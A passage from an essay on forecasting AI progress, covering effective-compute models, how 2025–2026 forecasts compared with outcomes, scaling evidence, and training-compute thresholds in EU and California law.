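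Hanson had asked Moravec for such an equation in 1998. The exponents remain a modelling choice. Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values, but it does depend on the assumption that neither input can easily replace the other, which matches the experience of the speech laboratories.

The effective compute formula also leaves out the fact that some methods help mainly when physical compute is large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that never trained at the larger scale would see almost no benefit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but lacked the data to test for it. Davidson thinks the effect on present measurements is small, because companies probably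 measure progress every few months, at roughly their current scale.

This defence convincingly explains why progress has been fast, but it means that forecasters need to know the total compute used for research more than the size of the final run, which is only a small part of it. Companies seldom publish that total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how they divide their compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. The equation also predicts an average rate, so it cannot anticipate a sudden change like the arrival of reasoning models.

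### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who are expert forecasters of world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

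| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
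| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. He says this was partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress midway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misread the scores, since a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

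Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey covering a single year were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. The medians were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

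The errors were larger for forecasts that looked further ahead, and most were in the same direction. Most of these forecasters weren't calculating from training compute, so the results are weak evidence about whether a careful compute model would have done better. But forecasting cautiously between two trends did not prevent the errors. In early 2025, Todd expected four sources of progress to keep working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at the time of use, and software that lets models act as agents. All four did. Training compute doesn't include the last two.

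### The three steps in present forecasts

AI programs now use the computing power that cheaper hardware provides, and forecasters no longer have to infer this. Moravec had to explain why AI programs had stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years. Today's forecasters start with training compute, the number of operations developers used to train a model, which has grown only partly because chips became cheaper. Secrecy makes this number hard to estimate. Moravec could look up the speed of a workstation, but people outside Anthropic overestimated the training compute of its models even when those models were already on sale.

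The evidence that more compute improves scores is much stronger than it was for the older forecasts. Scaling experiments vary the compute and hold the recipe fixed, which none of the speech laboratories did with their 2004 models. In chess, the gain from each doubling shrank as Stockfish searched more positions. Ho and colleagues found no such flattening within the LLaMA families, where capability grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But each family covers a limited range of sizes, and the gain from a tenfold increase in compute differed by more than half between families.

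Scores in speech recognition and on *Jeopardy!* had overstated what the systems could do elsewhere, but a recent forecast in mathematics underestimated AI. Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and finding something new, and gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, about the time the FrontierMath scores approached their ceiling. The gap between scores and practical results is much wider in ordinary work. By the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks, which was more than forecasters expected but still a small share for systems with such high scores.

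### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use the same proxy to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Such thresholds are easy to state, and developers can check them before a model exists. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws assume AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. He also suggested that pretraining might be running out of gains, which looks wrong after OpenAI's 2026 results. His worry about the thresholds looks better founded, because most of that year's Claude models would fall below California's.

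backslashN thinks Anthropic's figure is also bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since capable models may soon need less compute than the monitoring is designed to catch. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thought this much better than a limit on compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a company at its limit would push harder on reinforcement learning and use the wait to look for better ways to train.
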